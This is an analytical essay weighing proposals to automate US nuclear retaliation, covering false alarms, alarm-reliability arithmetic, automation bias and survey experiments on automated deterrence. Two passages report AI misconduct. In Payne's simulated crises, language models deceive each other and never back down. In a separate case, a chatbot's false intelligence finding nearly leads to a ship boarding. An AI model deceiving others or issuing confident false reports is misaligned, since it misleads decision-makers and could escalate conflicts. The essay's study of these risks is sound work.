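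Such an attack would be difficult to carry out. The attacker would have to copy an earlier satellite launch, using the same launch site, rocket and type of orbit. Countries normally announce launches at least two days ahead, so the attacker could not easily act on short notice. Several launches at once would look suspicious, and a single rocket could carry only a few warheads. Wright and Fetter think a government would take this risk only in an extreme crisis, if it already expected an American nuclear strike. By then, they suggest, the United States might have moved the president or the president's successors to aircraft or protected sites and planned its responses in advance.

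This partly supports Lowther and McGiffin's case for deciding on responses before an attack, but not their case for automation. An automated launch would be most useful if a surprise attack came in a period of calm, before anyone had moved the leaders, and Wright and Fetter consider that unlikely. The attack would be much harder to complete against a government that had prepared for a crisis.

### What the Hague Centre's experts thought

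Ellison and colleagues asked 25 specialists in deterrence, disarmament and strategic stability how much each of five new technologies affected stability. The specialists came from Europe, North America, South and East Asia and South Africa. They scored each technology from one to five for several military tasks, and their report gives the share who chose four or five.

Hypersonic weapons scored much higher for attack than for interference with the command network. For a "bolt from the blue", which the report defines as a no-notice offensive meant to bring quick defeat, 14 of 25 people (56 percent) gave them a high score, and 68 percent did so for a disarming strike on nuclear forces. Four people (16 percent) gave them a high score for disrupting an enemy's ability to choose targets and analyse incoming attacks, and 24 percent did so for disrupting communications and early warning. For disrupting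 communications and early warning, 85 percent gave a high score to space weapons and satellites, and 81 percent to cyberweapons.

These experts seem to share the concern about surprise but not the view that fast missiles are the main danger to the command links. If they are right, the risk that an order would never reach the submarines comes largely from attacks on satellites and computers, and a faster decision does little to protect against those attacks.

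The survey is weak evidence. It records the opinions of 25 people, and the report does not say how they were chosen. Some may not have answered every question, since 85 percent is not a whole number of people out of 25. They scored effects on stability in general and were not asked how much time an American president would have to respond. The report also attributes the high scores for hypersonic weapons partly to their supposed ability to shorten early warning, but Tracy and Wright dispute that they shorten warning from satellites. Still, the gap between the scores for attack and for disrupting communications is too large to dismiss, even in a small group.

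### What O'Brien would do instead

O'Brien names several cheaper ways to make sure leaders can command their forces: mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure, letters of last resort for submarines, and a new Air Force One that can refuel in the air. These measures solve different parts of the problem, and he says little about how each would work.

Refuelling gives an airborne president more time to gather information and give orders from a fairly safe place. It does nothing for a president who is still in the White House when the warning comes, so it helps only if the president leaves early, during a crisis. Wright and Fetter include the mobile command aircraft and their bases among the likely targets, so these command posts similarly protect the chain of command only if some of them are in the air or dispersed before the attack. When tensions rise, the United States could revive its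 Cold War practice of keeping a command aircraft in the air around the clock.

Redundant communication links address Lowther and McGiffin's fear most directly. If an enemy has to destroy many radio stations, satellites and relay aircraft to cut off the submarines, five or ten warheads are no longer enough. But if the president is killed, someone else with legal authority must still be alive to use the links.

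A letter of last resort covers the case in which nobody is left to give the order, or no message gets through, and it leaves the submarine captain to judge whether the government is gone. The captain can take days to decide, because the submarine is hidden and its missiles will still be there. The letter would not help the silo missiles, which an enemy might destroy long before anyone was sure that the government was gone.

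## Whether an automated system could be trusted to recognise an attack

A submarine captain with a letter of last resort can take days to be sure that an attack has happened. Lowther and McGiffin's system would have only minutes, and it would save the most time if it launched without waiting for people to check its warning. Since 2019, critics have doubted that software could be reliable enough to launch without that check. They cite past false alarms, the lack of any real nuclear missile attack to learn from, people's tendency to trust machines, and an enemy's ability to deceive or destroy sensors.

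### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 an American missile warning system falsely showed a Soviet nuclear attack after receiving a test scenario by mistake. According to the CSIS essay, officers recognised the error only by checking the warning against the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the Air Force's network of warning radars.

A machine's response would have depended on the data it received. Software that had only the faulty feed would have had no basis for rejecting it, because designers try to make test scenarios look like real attacks. Software trained on such scenarios might even have classified the feed as an attack with unusually high confidence. But software that also received the radar data could have detected the same disagreement that the officers found, and probably sooner. The 1979 error is therefore a better argument for a second source of evidence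 than for human judgment, since a computer can also compare two sources.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 would have been harder for a machine to recognise. On the night of 25–26 September, during a period of high tension, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer for the Soviet satellite warning system when it reported five missiles coming from the United States. He had only minutes to respond, and his checks showed that the satellite was working properly. He still told his commanders that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought the United States was unlikely to open a surprise attack with only five missiles. Investigators later found that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but Field and CSIS agree that he reported the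 warning and called it false.

In 1983, a machine with only the satellite's data would probably have reported sunlight on clouds as an attack, and an automated system might have launched in response. The satellite had passed its checks, and Petrov doubted the warning because of his idea of how a nuclear war would begin. A programmer could have turned that idea into a rule that a handful of missiles is probably an error, and the rule would have worked in that case. But Wright and Fetter estimate that as few as five warheads might disable the American command system. Lowther and McGiffin fear this kind of attack most, and a system with Petrov's rule would ignore it.

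Lowther's reply that people also make mistakes has some force here. Petrov was right, but the same hunch would have been wrong if the Americans had really fired five missiles, and nobody knows how many other officers would have shared it. The historical record includes false alarms that people dismissed but no real attack, so it can't show whether they would have recognised one. Still, none of these false alarms led to a mistaken launch, which nobody could have reversed.

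Neither false alarm would have met Perimeter's conditions, because no nuclear weapon had exploded.

### Learning from simulated attacks

Most modern AI learns patterns from large numbers of examples. Michael Horowitz told Field that no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so an algorithm for early warning would rely "entirely on simulated data". A simulation contains its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack, so a system could pass every test and still fail against an attack the designers had not imagined.

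Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT and a former deputy director for strategic stability at the Pentagon's Joint Staff, argues that AI could help officers assess a suspected launch faster by comparing it with records of many earlier missile launches. He notes in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that computers already do much of the processing of the infrared and radar data behind American missile warnings. He considers the risk of a false alarm from AI "likely modest" compared with the risk from the semi-automated system that the United States already uses.

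Long is right that Horowitz's "entirely" is too strong. A rocket gives off much the same heat on a test flight as in an attack, so software can be trained on test launches to recognise a missile. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Software like this might have detected in 1983 that the light on the clouds did not behave like a rising rocket.

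A missile in flight may not be an attack, since it could be on a test, carrying a satellite, or heading for another country. Agahi writes that judging whether a launch is a real threat requires an understanding of the political and military situation, which AI may lack. Long suggests adding intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness and patrols. That would help an officer, but software could learn little from it about which combination of signs would precede a real attack, because none of the many past periods of high readiness ended in a nuclear missile attack.

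Data is also scarcest for the weapons that prompted Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. Rautenbach notes that data on older ballistic missiles is extensive, but that designers may have to simulate it for newer, less tested ones. Software might therefore recognise an ordinary ICBM very reliably but a glide vehicle or stealthy cruise missile much less reliably.

Rautenbach adds that machine learning can be brittle, meaning that a small change in the data can make a good system fail. In one experiment, graduate students in California added one or two random pixels to the screen, and a program that had consistently won Atari video games failed. He also worries about bias in the training data. Amazon dropped a program for sorting job applications because it had learned to prefer men from the company's earlier hiring, which was mostly of men. A warning system might learn to give too much weight to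 a rival's routine military activity and report an attack when there was none.

Some early criticisms of AI are no longer very persuasive. In 2019 CSIS cited self-driving cars that had trouble with jaywalking pedestrians and bad weather, and a test in which Amazon's face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of 25,000 police photographs. These examples, like the Atari experiment, describe the software of that time. AI has improved greatly since, and critics can no longer argue that failures at such everyday tasks rule it out for missile warning.

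Better software does not solve the problem of testing. Developers can try a self-driving car on real roads and correct its mistakes, but the first real test of a system that recognises nuclear attacks would be a nuclear war. Long's records help with part of the testing, but a simulation must supply the rest, including damaged sensors, jammed communications and an enemy trying to confuse the system.

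At a meeting of more than 60 specialists held by the Federation of American Scientists in February 2026, some described current AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. This unevenness makes it hard to certify a model for general use. The Federation proposes a special testing programme for AI in nuclear systems, which would measure false alarms, resistance to manipulation, changes in performance over time, and how well people and software work together. Such a programme could show that a system was unfit, but passing it would be much weaker evidence that the system was safe, since the testers would have chosen the conditions.

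### Why most alarms could be false

Amazon responded to the face recognition test by saying the testers had left the software at its default setting, which reports a match at 80 percent confidence. It recommended 95 percent for police work. CSIS then asked what level would be acceptable for nuclear weapons, 95 percent or perhaps 99.

An accuracy figure alone does not show whether an alarm can be trusted, because that also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack in any year is 0.1 percent, and that a warning system catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the years without one. That false-alarm rate is not especially pessimistic, since the United States had false alarms in both 1979 and 1980. On these assumptions, only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

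Over 100,000 such years, 100 would bring a real attack, and the system would catch 99 of them. The other 99,900 years would bring 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 percent, would be real. An officer who received an alarm should think an attack 90 times more likely than before, but should still expect the alarm to be false. The alarm would justify waking the president but not launching. A machine that launched on every alarm would start about ten wars by mistake for each real attack it answered.

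A second sensor changes the result greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose that the second sensor also catches 99 percent of real attacks but confirms only one false alarm in 100, and that the system treats an attack as real only if both sensors report it. In the third row of the table, one false alarm in ten instead comes from a fault that makes both sensors report an attack.

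| Over 100,000 years | Real attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two sensors that sometimes share a fault | 98 | 109 | 47% |

The chance of at least one false alarm in 50 years is about 40 percent with one sensor and about 0.5 percent with two independent sensors. The Pentagon has its two-source rule for this reason, and a designer could build the same rule into an automated system.

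The third row shows how much the rule depends on the sensors being independent. If a test scenario like the one in 1979 entered a computer that combined satellite and radar data, the satellites and radar would seem to agree. Adding AI that fuses all the data early could therefore make the system less safe, even if the AI were more accurate than the software it replaced.

Confirmation also takes time. In Fetter and Sankaran's example, this includes a nine-minute delay before radar detects a glider. Waiting for the radar makes the alarm far more trustworthy but uses up most of the time that Lowther and McGiffin wanted to save. A system that did not wait would act on the evidence in the first row of the table.

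A larger share of alarms would be real if leaders switched the system on only in a crisis. If the chance of an attack during a severe crisis is 5 percent and the chance of a false alarm is still 1 percent, about 84 percent of alarms would be real, even with one sensor. But a crisis could also make false alarms more common, because of jamming, damaged satellites and unusual military flights. If the chance of a false alarm also rose to 5 percent, only about half of the alarms would be real. A system that was off in calm periods also could not respond to a surprise attack during one.

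### Deceived and destroyed sensors

The calculation assumes that errors happen by chance, but an enemy would try to cause them. O'Brien's warning about planted data and damaged sensors therefore matters even if the software is accurate.

He uses it to criticise Lowther and McGiffin's comparison with AlphaGo Zero. A Go player may hide a plan, but both players can see every stone on the board. In a war, the system would have to work out even the current situation from reports that might be false or missing.

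Data can also be wrong without enemy interference. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system, and that the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command software, is still in question. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since upgraded it to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

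There are good replies to O'Brien. He concedes that people would struggle with bad data too, so his argument counts against automation only if machines would struggle more. Agahi suggests that AI may help find false data by looking for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings that point to a fault. An enemy planning a nuclear attack would also want to hide it, and faking an attack on a country with automatic retaliation would be suicidal if that country blamed the right enemy. A third party might still fake one in the hope of starting a war between two others.

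The hardest case is a loss of data. Lowther and McGiffin expect an enemy to attack the command network first, so several satellites going silent could be the start of a nuclear strike. It could also be part of a conventional war, because the same satellites and links often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Treating the silence as evidence of a nuclear attack might lead the system to turn a conventional war into a nuclear one, but ignoring it might leave the system with too little information to recognise a real attack. O'Brien asks how a system built to be unaffected by such losses would solve the problem any better than the people it replaced.

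Officers would face the same uncertainty but have more ways to deal with it. They could call an ally, ask a ship's crew what they had seen, or advise the president to contact the other government. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that a slow response can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy and other human contacts. This advantage shrinks if there really are only a few minutes. The officer and the machine might then both be guessing, and the choice between them would depend on which mistake was worse.

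### Whether people would catch the machine's mistakes

Many critics want AI to advise and a person to decide. The weakness of this arrangement is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Horowitz warned in his interview with Field that "the Petrov of the future" might not use his judgment, or might not exist.

Field supported this with an experiment on pilots that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998 as *Automation Bias*. Pilots who were used to computerised cockpits flew a simulator, and the researchers arranged for the automated equipment to be wrong or miss something at certain points. In one case it falsely warned of an engine fire, and no other instrument supported the warning. The pilots had told the researchers they would not trust such a warning without other evidence, but in the simulator they did. Some also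 remembered seeing evidence that had not been there.

The false memories are a particular problem for nuclear warning, which depends on several people reporting separately what they know. An officer who sincerely but wrongly remembered a second indication would mislead the others on the conference line, who might count the report as confirmation.

In the same experiment, the researchers told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt personally responsible for how they used the equipment checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is modest support for the idea that people check a machine more carefully when they feel responsible for the result, because the researchers found the pattern only when they went back through their results, and careful pilots may be the ones who feel responsible.

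More recent studies suggest that AI's fluent language makes the problem worse. According to Defense One (2026), Wharton researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper reports that a popular chatbot's tendency to flatter its users gives them false confidence. Neither study concerns missile warning officers, who train for false alarms.

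A supporter of Lowther and McGiffin could argue that automation bias favours their system, because if officers will accept whatever the machine reports, asking them adds delay and very little safety. Keating also notes that total errors tend to fall as systems become more automated, even though people cause a larger share of the remaining errors.

Automation bias would justify removing the human only if people almost never overrode the machine. An officer who wrongly accepted half of all false alarms would still stop the other half, and Petrov rejected a warning from a satellite that had passed every check. Automation bias is a good reason to doubt that a human in the loop makes an AI warning system safe, but removing the human would not make the warnings any more accurate.

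Long's essay for the Federation of American Scientists describes how reliance on AI could grow in small steps. An aide might first replace the president's printed book of war plans with the same pages on a tablet. Later versions could add links to other databases, then offer information the president had not known to ask for, and finally recommend a response. Long thinks each step may be reasonable but urges considerable caution, because so little is known about how people's judgment interacts with advanced AI.

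A case that became public in September 2026 shows that a mistaken finding can influence military planning. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, described a report that had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

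An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

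Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, offered no immediate comment either. The claim about war is one person's opinion, since boarding the ship might not have led to fighting.

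The case had nothing to do with missile warning, but the same kind of error could occur there. A single chatbot had drawn its conclusion from two kinds of intelligence, which a reader might have mistaken for agreement between two independent sources. The standard format hid the signs that might have made an experienced reader suspicious.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source of the data. According to Schuler, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking information that AI produces.

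People caught the error, which is the best argument for keeping them in the process. But they caught it late, and only because a ship moves slowly enough to allow a second look. Officers who received an equally polished false warning of incoming missiles would have only minutes to find the error.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also begun to study how language models behave when they make the decisions in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. The models tried to deceive one another and reasoned about what the other side believed. None ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under severe pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

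Payne gave the models no satellite data and did not ask them whether a warning was real, so the experiment tested their choices but not their ability to detect an attack. The software in Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 design would also have much less freedom than Payne's models, because it would choose from responses the president had already approved. The models may have treated the crisis as a game, and newer ones may behave differently.

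The results are still a reason to be wary of letting a language model judge how strongly to respond in the "decide" step, even within limits set by a president. They provide no evidence about whether such a model could tell five missiles from sunlight on clouds.

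## Whether an automatic threat would deter better

Lowther and McGiffin want a system that would never have to fire. They expect an adversary to be less likely to attack if it is sure of an automatic response, so even a machine that sometimes made mistakes might make nuclear war less likely overall. Whether they are right depends on how much an adversary now doubts that the United States would retaliate, and on how much of that doubt a machine could remove.

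### What automation adds to a threat

An adversary planning a first strike could hope to escape retaliation in three ways. The strike might kill everyone who could order a response, or leave survivors unable to get an order to the forces in time. Or a surviving leader might choose not to retaliate, because doing so could not undo the attack and would probably bring another. A system with preset instructions needs no surviving leader or time for consultation, and nobody can decide against retaliating after the attack.

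Lowther and McGiffin write mostly about leaders who are dead or cut off. The argument about a leader's will is older and comes from the American strategist Thomas Schelling. He compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Political scientists call this "tying hands".

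Schwartz and Horowitz apply the idea to automation. Using nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate would be irrational, so a leader's threat to use them is hard to believe. A computer would carry out the threat regardless, unless its programmers had made it weigh the costs.

Invented figures can illustrate how much this might matter. Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a leader with authority would survive a strike, a 90 percent chance that this leader's order would get through, and a 95 percent chance that the leader would choose to give it. The combined chance of retaliation is about 77 percent. If the adversary also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an automated system would respond when the leaders did not, the combined chance rises to about 88 percent.

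An automatic system adds less certainty when the adversary already expects retaliation. If the adversary is already 98 percent sure of it, because of submarines and backup commanders, a perfect machine could add only two percentage points. Few governments would start a nuclear war even with a 23 percent chance of escaping retaliation, so the extra certainty matters mainly against a government that is willing to gamble. Lowther and McGiffin tell policymakers to expect that kind of adversary.

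### Whether the adversary would know and believe

An automatic threat cannot deter anyone who has not heard of it. Field recalls the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a "Doomsday Machine" without telling the United States, and an American attack sets it off. Dr. Strangelove, the president's science adviser, tells the Soviet ambassador that the whole point of the machine is lost "if you keep it a secret".

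Announcing the system would deter an adversary only if the adversary believed the announcement. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a government is very unlikely to prove its claim by sharing the software's source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions, so other countries may doubt that they have done so. If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to claim to have systems they never built.

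Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim to have such a system more believable by demonstrating the system or telling rivals about it privately. It could also announce the system publicly, so that its leaders' reputations would suffer if they were caught lying. Rivals might also confirm the claim through spies or intercepted messages. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from a country that was losing a war, or from an autocratic government known to distrust its own military.

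These conditions fit Russia better than the United States, which has publicly committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. An American president would have to explain why that commitment no longer held. But Congress would have to fund an American system, and its debates over the funding would be fairly good evidence that the system was real.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a claim can deter an adversary who thinks there is some real chance that it is true. A government might stay deliberately vague, as Washington does about whether it would defend Taiwan. In the invented example above, a system that the adversary thought only 50 percent likely to exist and work still removed half of the remaining doubt.

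### Three experiments in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments with preregistered hypotheses to test whether automation makes a threat more persuasive. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research partly funded the work.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

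Schwartz and Horowitz varied whether a human or AI would carry out the threat. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system was switched on.

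People then answered questions on three main outcomes:

- Credibility: the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line.
- Effectiveness: how far they would support or oppose Britain joining other NATO forces in crossing it.
- Accidents: the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

The first survey, in September 2023, went to 800 British citizens recruited through the survey company Prolific. The second, in February 2024, went to about 1,060. For the second survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might allow someone to override the computer. They expected this change to make an effect harder to find.

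In October 2024 the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs) using the softer wording. Because the sample was so small, each MP read both versions, one with an automated threat and one with a threat under Putin's control, in random order. The table shows how their answers to the two versions differed.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | higher | no significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
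| Willingness to back down | higher | slightly higher, but not significant | higher (support for crossing the line about 9 points lower) |
| Perceived chance of an accident | over 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first survey, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent of respondents supported crossing it. The August 2026 article reports a shift in public belief of over 13 points, probably because it uses the second survey. It describes the shifts of 9 to 13 points as "meaningful but modest".

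The results for MPs are harder to interpret. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs. Chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in 50, but this was the only one of the three outcomes on which MPs' answers to the two versions clearly differed.

The result also does not fit the theory well. Automation was supposed to make people back down by convincing them that Russia would fire. MPs were more willing to back down after reading the automated version, but they did not think Russia was more likely to fire.

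Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with one, and may have preferred to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. If the second explanation is right, automation mainly gave politicians an excuse to back down, which a government deciding whether to launch a surprise attack doesn't need.

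Schwartz and Horowitz also expected automated threats to harm the country that made them by frightening its rivals into spending more on defence and keeping their own nuclear weapons. The first survey showed no significant difference between the two versions on these questions. An explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people so much that automating it could do little to alarm them further.

Schwartz and Horowitz find some advantage in automation but conclude that NATO countries should not adopt it because the risks of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation are too great. They want nuclear-armed states to strengthen their second-strike capabilities, which would make those states less vulnerable to automated threats and less tempted to build such systems.

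They also suggest threatening sanctions against countries that develop automated launch systems, and they want NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat in war games. They propose a legally binding agreement among nuclear powers to ban automated launch, although they admit compliance might be impossible to verify.

### What a survey can show about a crisis

The two public surveys randomly assigned each person a version to read, so differences between the groups beyond random variation come from the wording. This helps because history offers little evidence on automated threats. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which political elites and the public reacted in the same direction over 98 percent of the time. They surveyed MPs as well because other studies have found wide gaps between elites and the public on nuclear questions.

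But MPs risk nothing by answering a questionnaire. A prime minister in the same crisis would have military advisers, pressure from allies and perhaps conflicting intelligence, and would be responsible for the result. Fear might make a leader more cautious than the survey suggests, while anger or loyalty to an ally might make them less cautious. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger. Respondents were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, whereas a real government's hardest problem would be deciding whether to believe it.

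Survey respondents could say only how far they supported military action, but a real government could also attack the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which military officers, officials and academics played out a tense crisis. Many of the players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability chose to launch a nuclear attack. An automated system might therefore make a rival more cautious but also give it a new target.

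The scenario also differs from Lowther and McGiffin's proposal because Putin uses the threat to protect a conquest, while they want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz chose the conquest case partly because many scholars doubt that nuclear threats work for such purposes. Even scholars who are sceptical of nuclear threats in general accept that a country might retaliate after a nuclear attack, so automation has less to add to the credibility of that threat.

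In the scenario, the public's fear of accidents helps Putin, because people who think the machine might fire by mistake have another reason to give in. An American system that was always on would not have that advantage. Russia and China could not protect themselves from a false alarm by behaving well, because one could happen even when neither had done anything. They would have to live with the danger or try to disable the system.

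Schwartz and Horowitz do not claim to settle whether automation would deter a nuclear first strike, and they leave long-term deterrence outside a crisis to later research. They mention that some leaders without a secure second-strike capability might expect automation to help, because a decapitation strike would be less likely to prevent retaliation.

### What Horowitz has conceded

Horowitz's objections in 2019 were about automation bias, simulated training data and a second strike that was already secure. None concerned whether an adversary would take an automated threat more seriously. He already knew the steering-wheel argument in 2019, since he and Schwartz credit it partly to a journal article he published that year.

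He and Schwartz concede that automating a nuclear launch could give a country an advantage in some crises, even against a nuclear-armed opponent. They also accept that a country afraid of decapitation might have an understandable reason for automating, and they cite Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as an example of this reasoning. No such benefit came up in the 2019 interview.

Horowitz has not conceded that the United States is in that position, that software could reliably recognise an attack, or that an American dead hand would make an attack on the country less likely. The 2026 article repeats his warning about automation bias. His findings help explain why Russia might want an automated system, but they are much weaker evidence that the United States should build one.

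An article in War on the Rocks accepts that automated retaliation could be stabilising if adversaries knew about it, but reports a consensus among nuclear powers that the danger of an accidental war outweighs any benefit. According to its notes, the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI* discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Pentagon should use AI to understand how a conflict might escalate. But he thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good to strategic stability. Lowther's description of his critics as arms control advocates hardly fits Peters.

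### Declaring a policy of launch on warning

The United States could also try to remove an adversary's doubts about retaliation without a machine, by declaring a policy of launch on warning, promising to fire before the adversary's missiles landed. Ellison and colleagues, who also surveyed experts for the Hague Centre, see no sufficiently clear reason why a dead hand would deter an adversary more than such a declaration would.

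They accept that a dead hand could in theory support stability, if every adversary understood that any nuclear attack would bring an automatic, all-out strike on its cities. But they think this assumes that deterrence cannot fail and that no government would be irrational enough to attack an enemy's capital. If either assumption is wrong, the system would launch the strike it was meant to make unnecessary.

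The British experiments offer some evidence on this question, because respondents also read a version in which Putin warned NATO against using missiles or aircraft without mentioning nuclear weapons. Comparing all three versions shows how much of the effect came from making the threat explicit and how much from automating it. For MPs, the results were:

| | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
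|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Willingness to back down (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that an explicit threat under Putin's control produced about 80 percent of the total rise in credibility and about 70 percent of the rise in willingness to back down. This threat resembles a declared launch-on-warning policy, since Putin promises to fire immediately at the first sign of NATO action. The results for MPs therefore largely support the Hague Centre's view that a declaration provides most of the deterrent effect.

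The public's answers give less support to relying on a clear threat alone, because in the first survey automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points more than the explicit threat did. The comparison is also imperfect because Putin was threatening to answer a conventional strike, while launch on warning would answer a nuclear one. But if leaders think more like MPs than like the general public, a government could probably gain most of the benefit of automation by stating its policy clearly.

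A declared policy depends on a president who is alive and can give an order within minutes, but a missile launched from just offshore might reach Washington before the president had heard about it. A dead hand could still respond. The Hague Centre's comparison leaves out this difference, which is the main reason Lowther and McGiffin want automation.

Officers with delegated launch authority could also retaliate after a decapitation strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority in various circumstances, so killing the president would not necessarily have prevented nuclear retaliation. Delegation gives an officer great power, but it would also give an adversary reason to expect retaliation.

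### Whether a successor could stop the response

Ellison and colleagues also object to denying a president's legal successor the choice not to retaliate, and say technicians should not make that decision.

Lowther and McGiffin could answer that, in their 2024 version, the elected president selects the responses in advance and the technicians only build the means of carrying them out. This is a fair reply to the complaint about technicians if the software classifies the attack correctly.

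A president's advance approval of the system is a weaker reply to the argument about succession. The authority to order a nuclear strike belongs to the office and passes to the successor when the president dies. The successor could withdraw the earlier instruction at any time, just as a living president could, but a system that fired within minutes would use the successor's authority before the successor could be consulted.

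The new president might also know things that the old one could not have foreseen. Suppose a rogue commander had fired the missile that destroyed Washington, and the commander's government immediately offered to stop fighting. The dead president, having chosen the response months earlier, could not have taken that offer into account.

A designer could let the successor intervene by making the system wait, perhaps for an hour, and respond only if nobody with legal authority had cancelled the response. An adversary could then not escape retaliation by killing every leader or cutting them all off, but it could still hope that a surviving successor would cancel. The United States would also lose any silo missiles that the attack destroyed during the delay, and the system would need communication links that still worked afterward. Lowther and McGiffin want to respond before the attack can disable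 the network, so this design would not meet their main concern.

But the successor's veto might weaken deterrence only slightly. An adversary counting on a veto would be betting that a leader whose capital had just been destroyed would show restraint. The second British survey offers a little evidence that a threat can remain credible despite such uncertainty. Its wording left open whether someone could override the machine, and the public still thought the automated threat more likely to end in nuclear use than the one under Putin's control. The effect on willingness to back down was too small to be statistically significant.

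## Whether any US official took the idea up

No serving American official appears to have publicly backed an automated nuclear response since Lowther and McGiffin proposed one in 2019. The Pentagon's AI chief rejected the idea the following month, and the rules on nuclear AI that the government has since written favour human control. But most of them are weaker than they look, and some do not rule out the part of their plan in which a president chooses responses before an attack.

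### Shanahan's answer

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan rejected the idea at an intelligence conference at Georgetown University in September 2019, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*. He was then director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which worked to bring AI into the armed forces. He had read the *War on the Rocks* article, and his "immediate answer" to its title was "No. We do not." He called himself the strongest proponent of military AI his listeners would find, "but there is one area where I pause", which was nuclear command and control.

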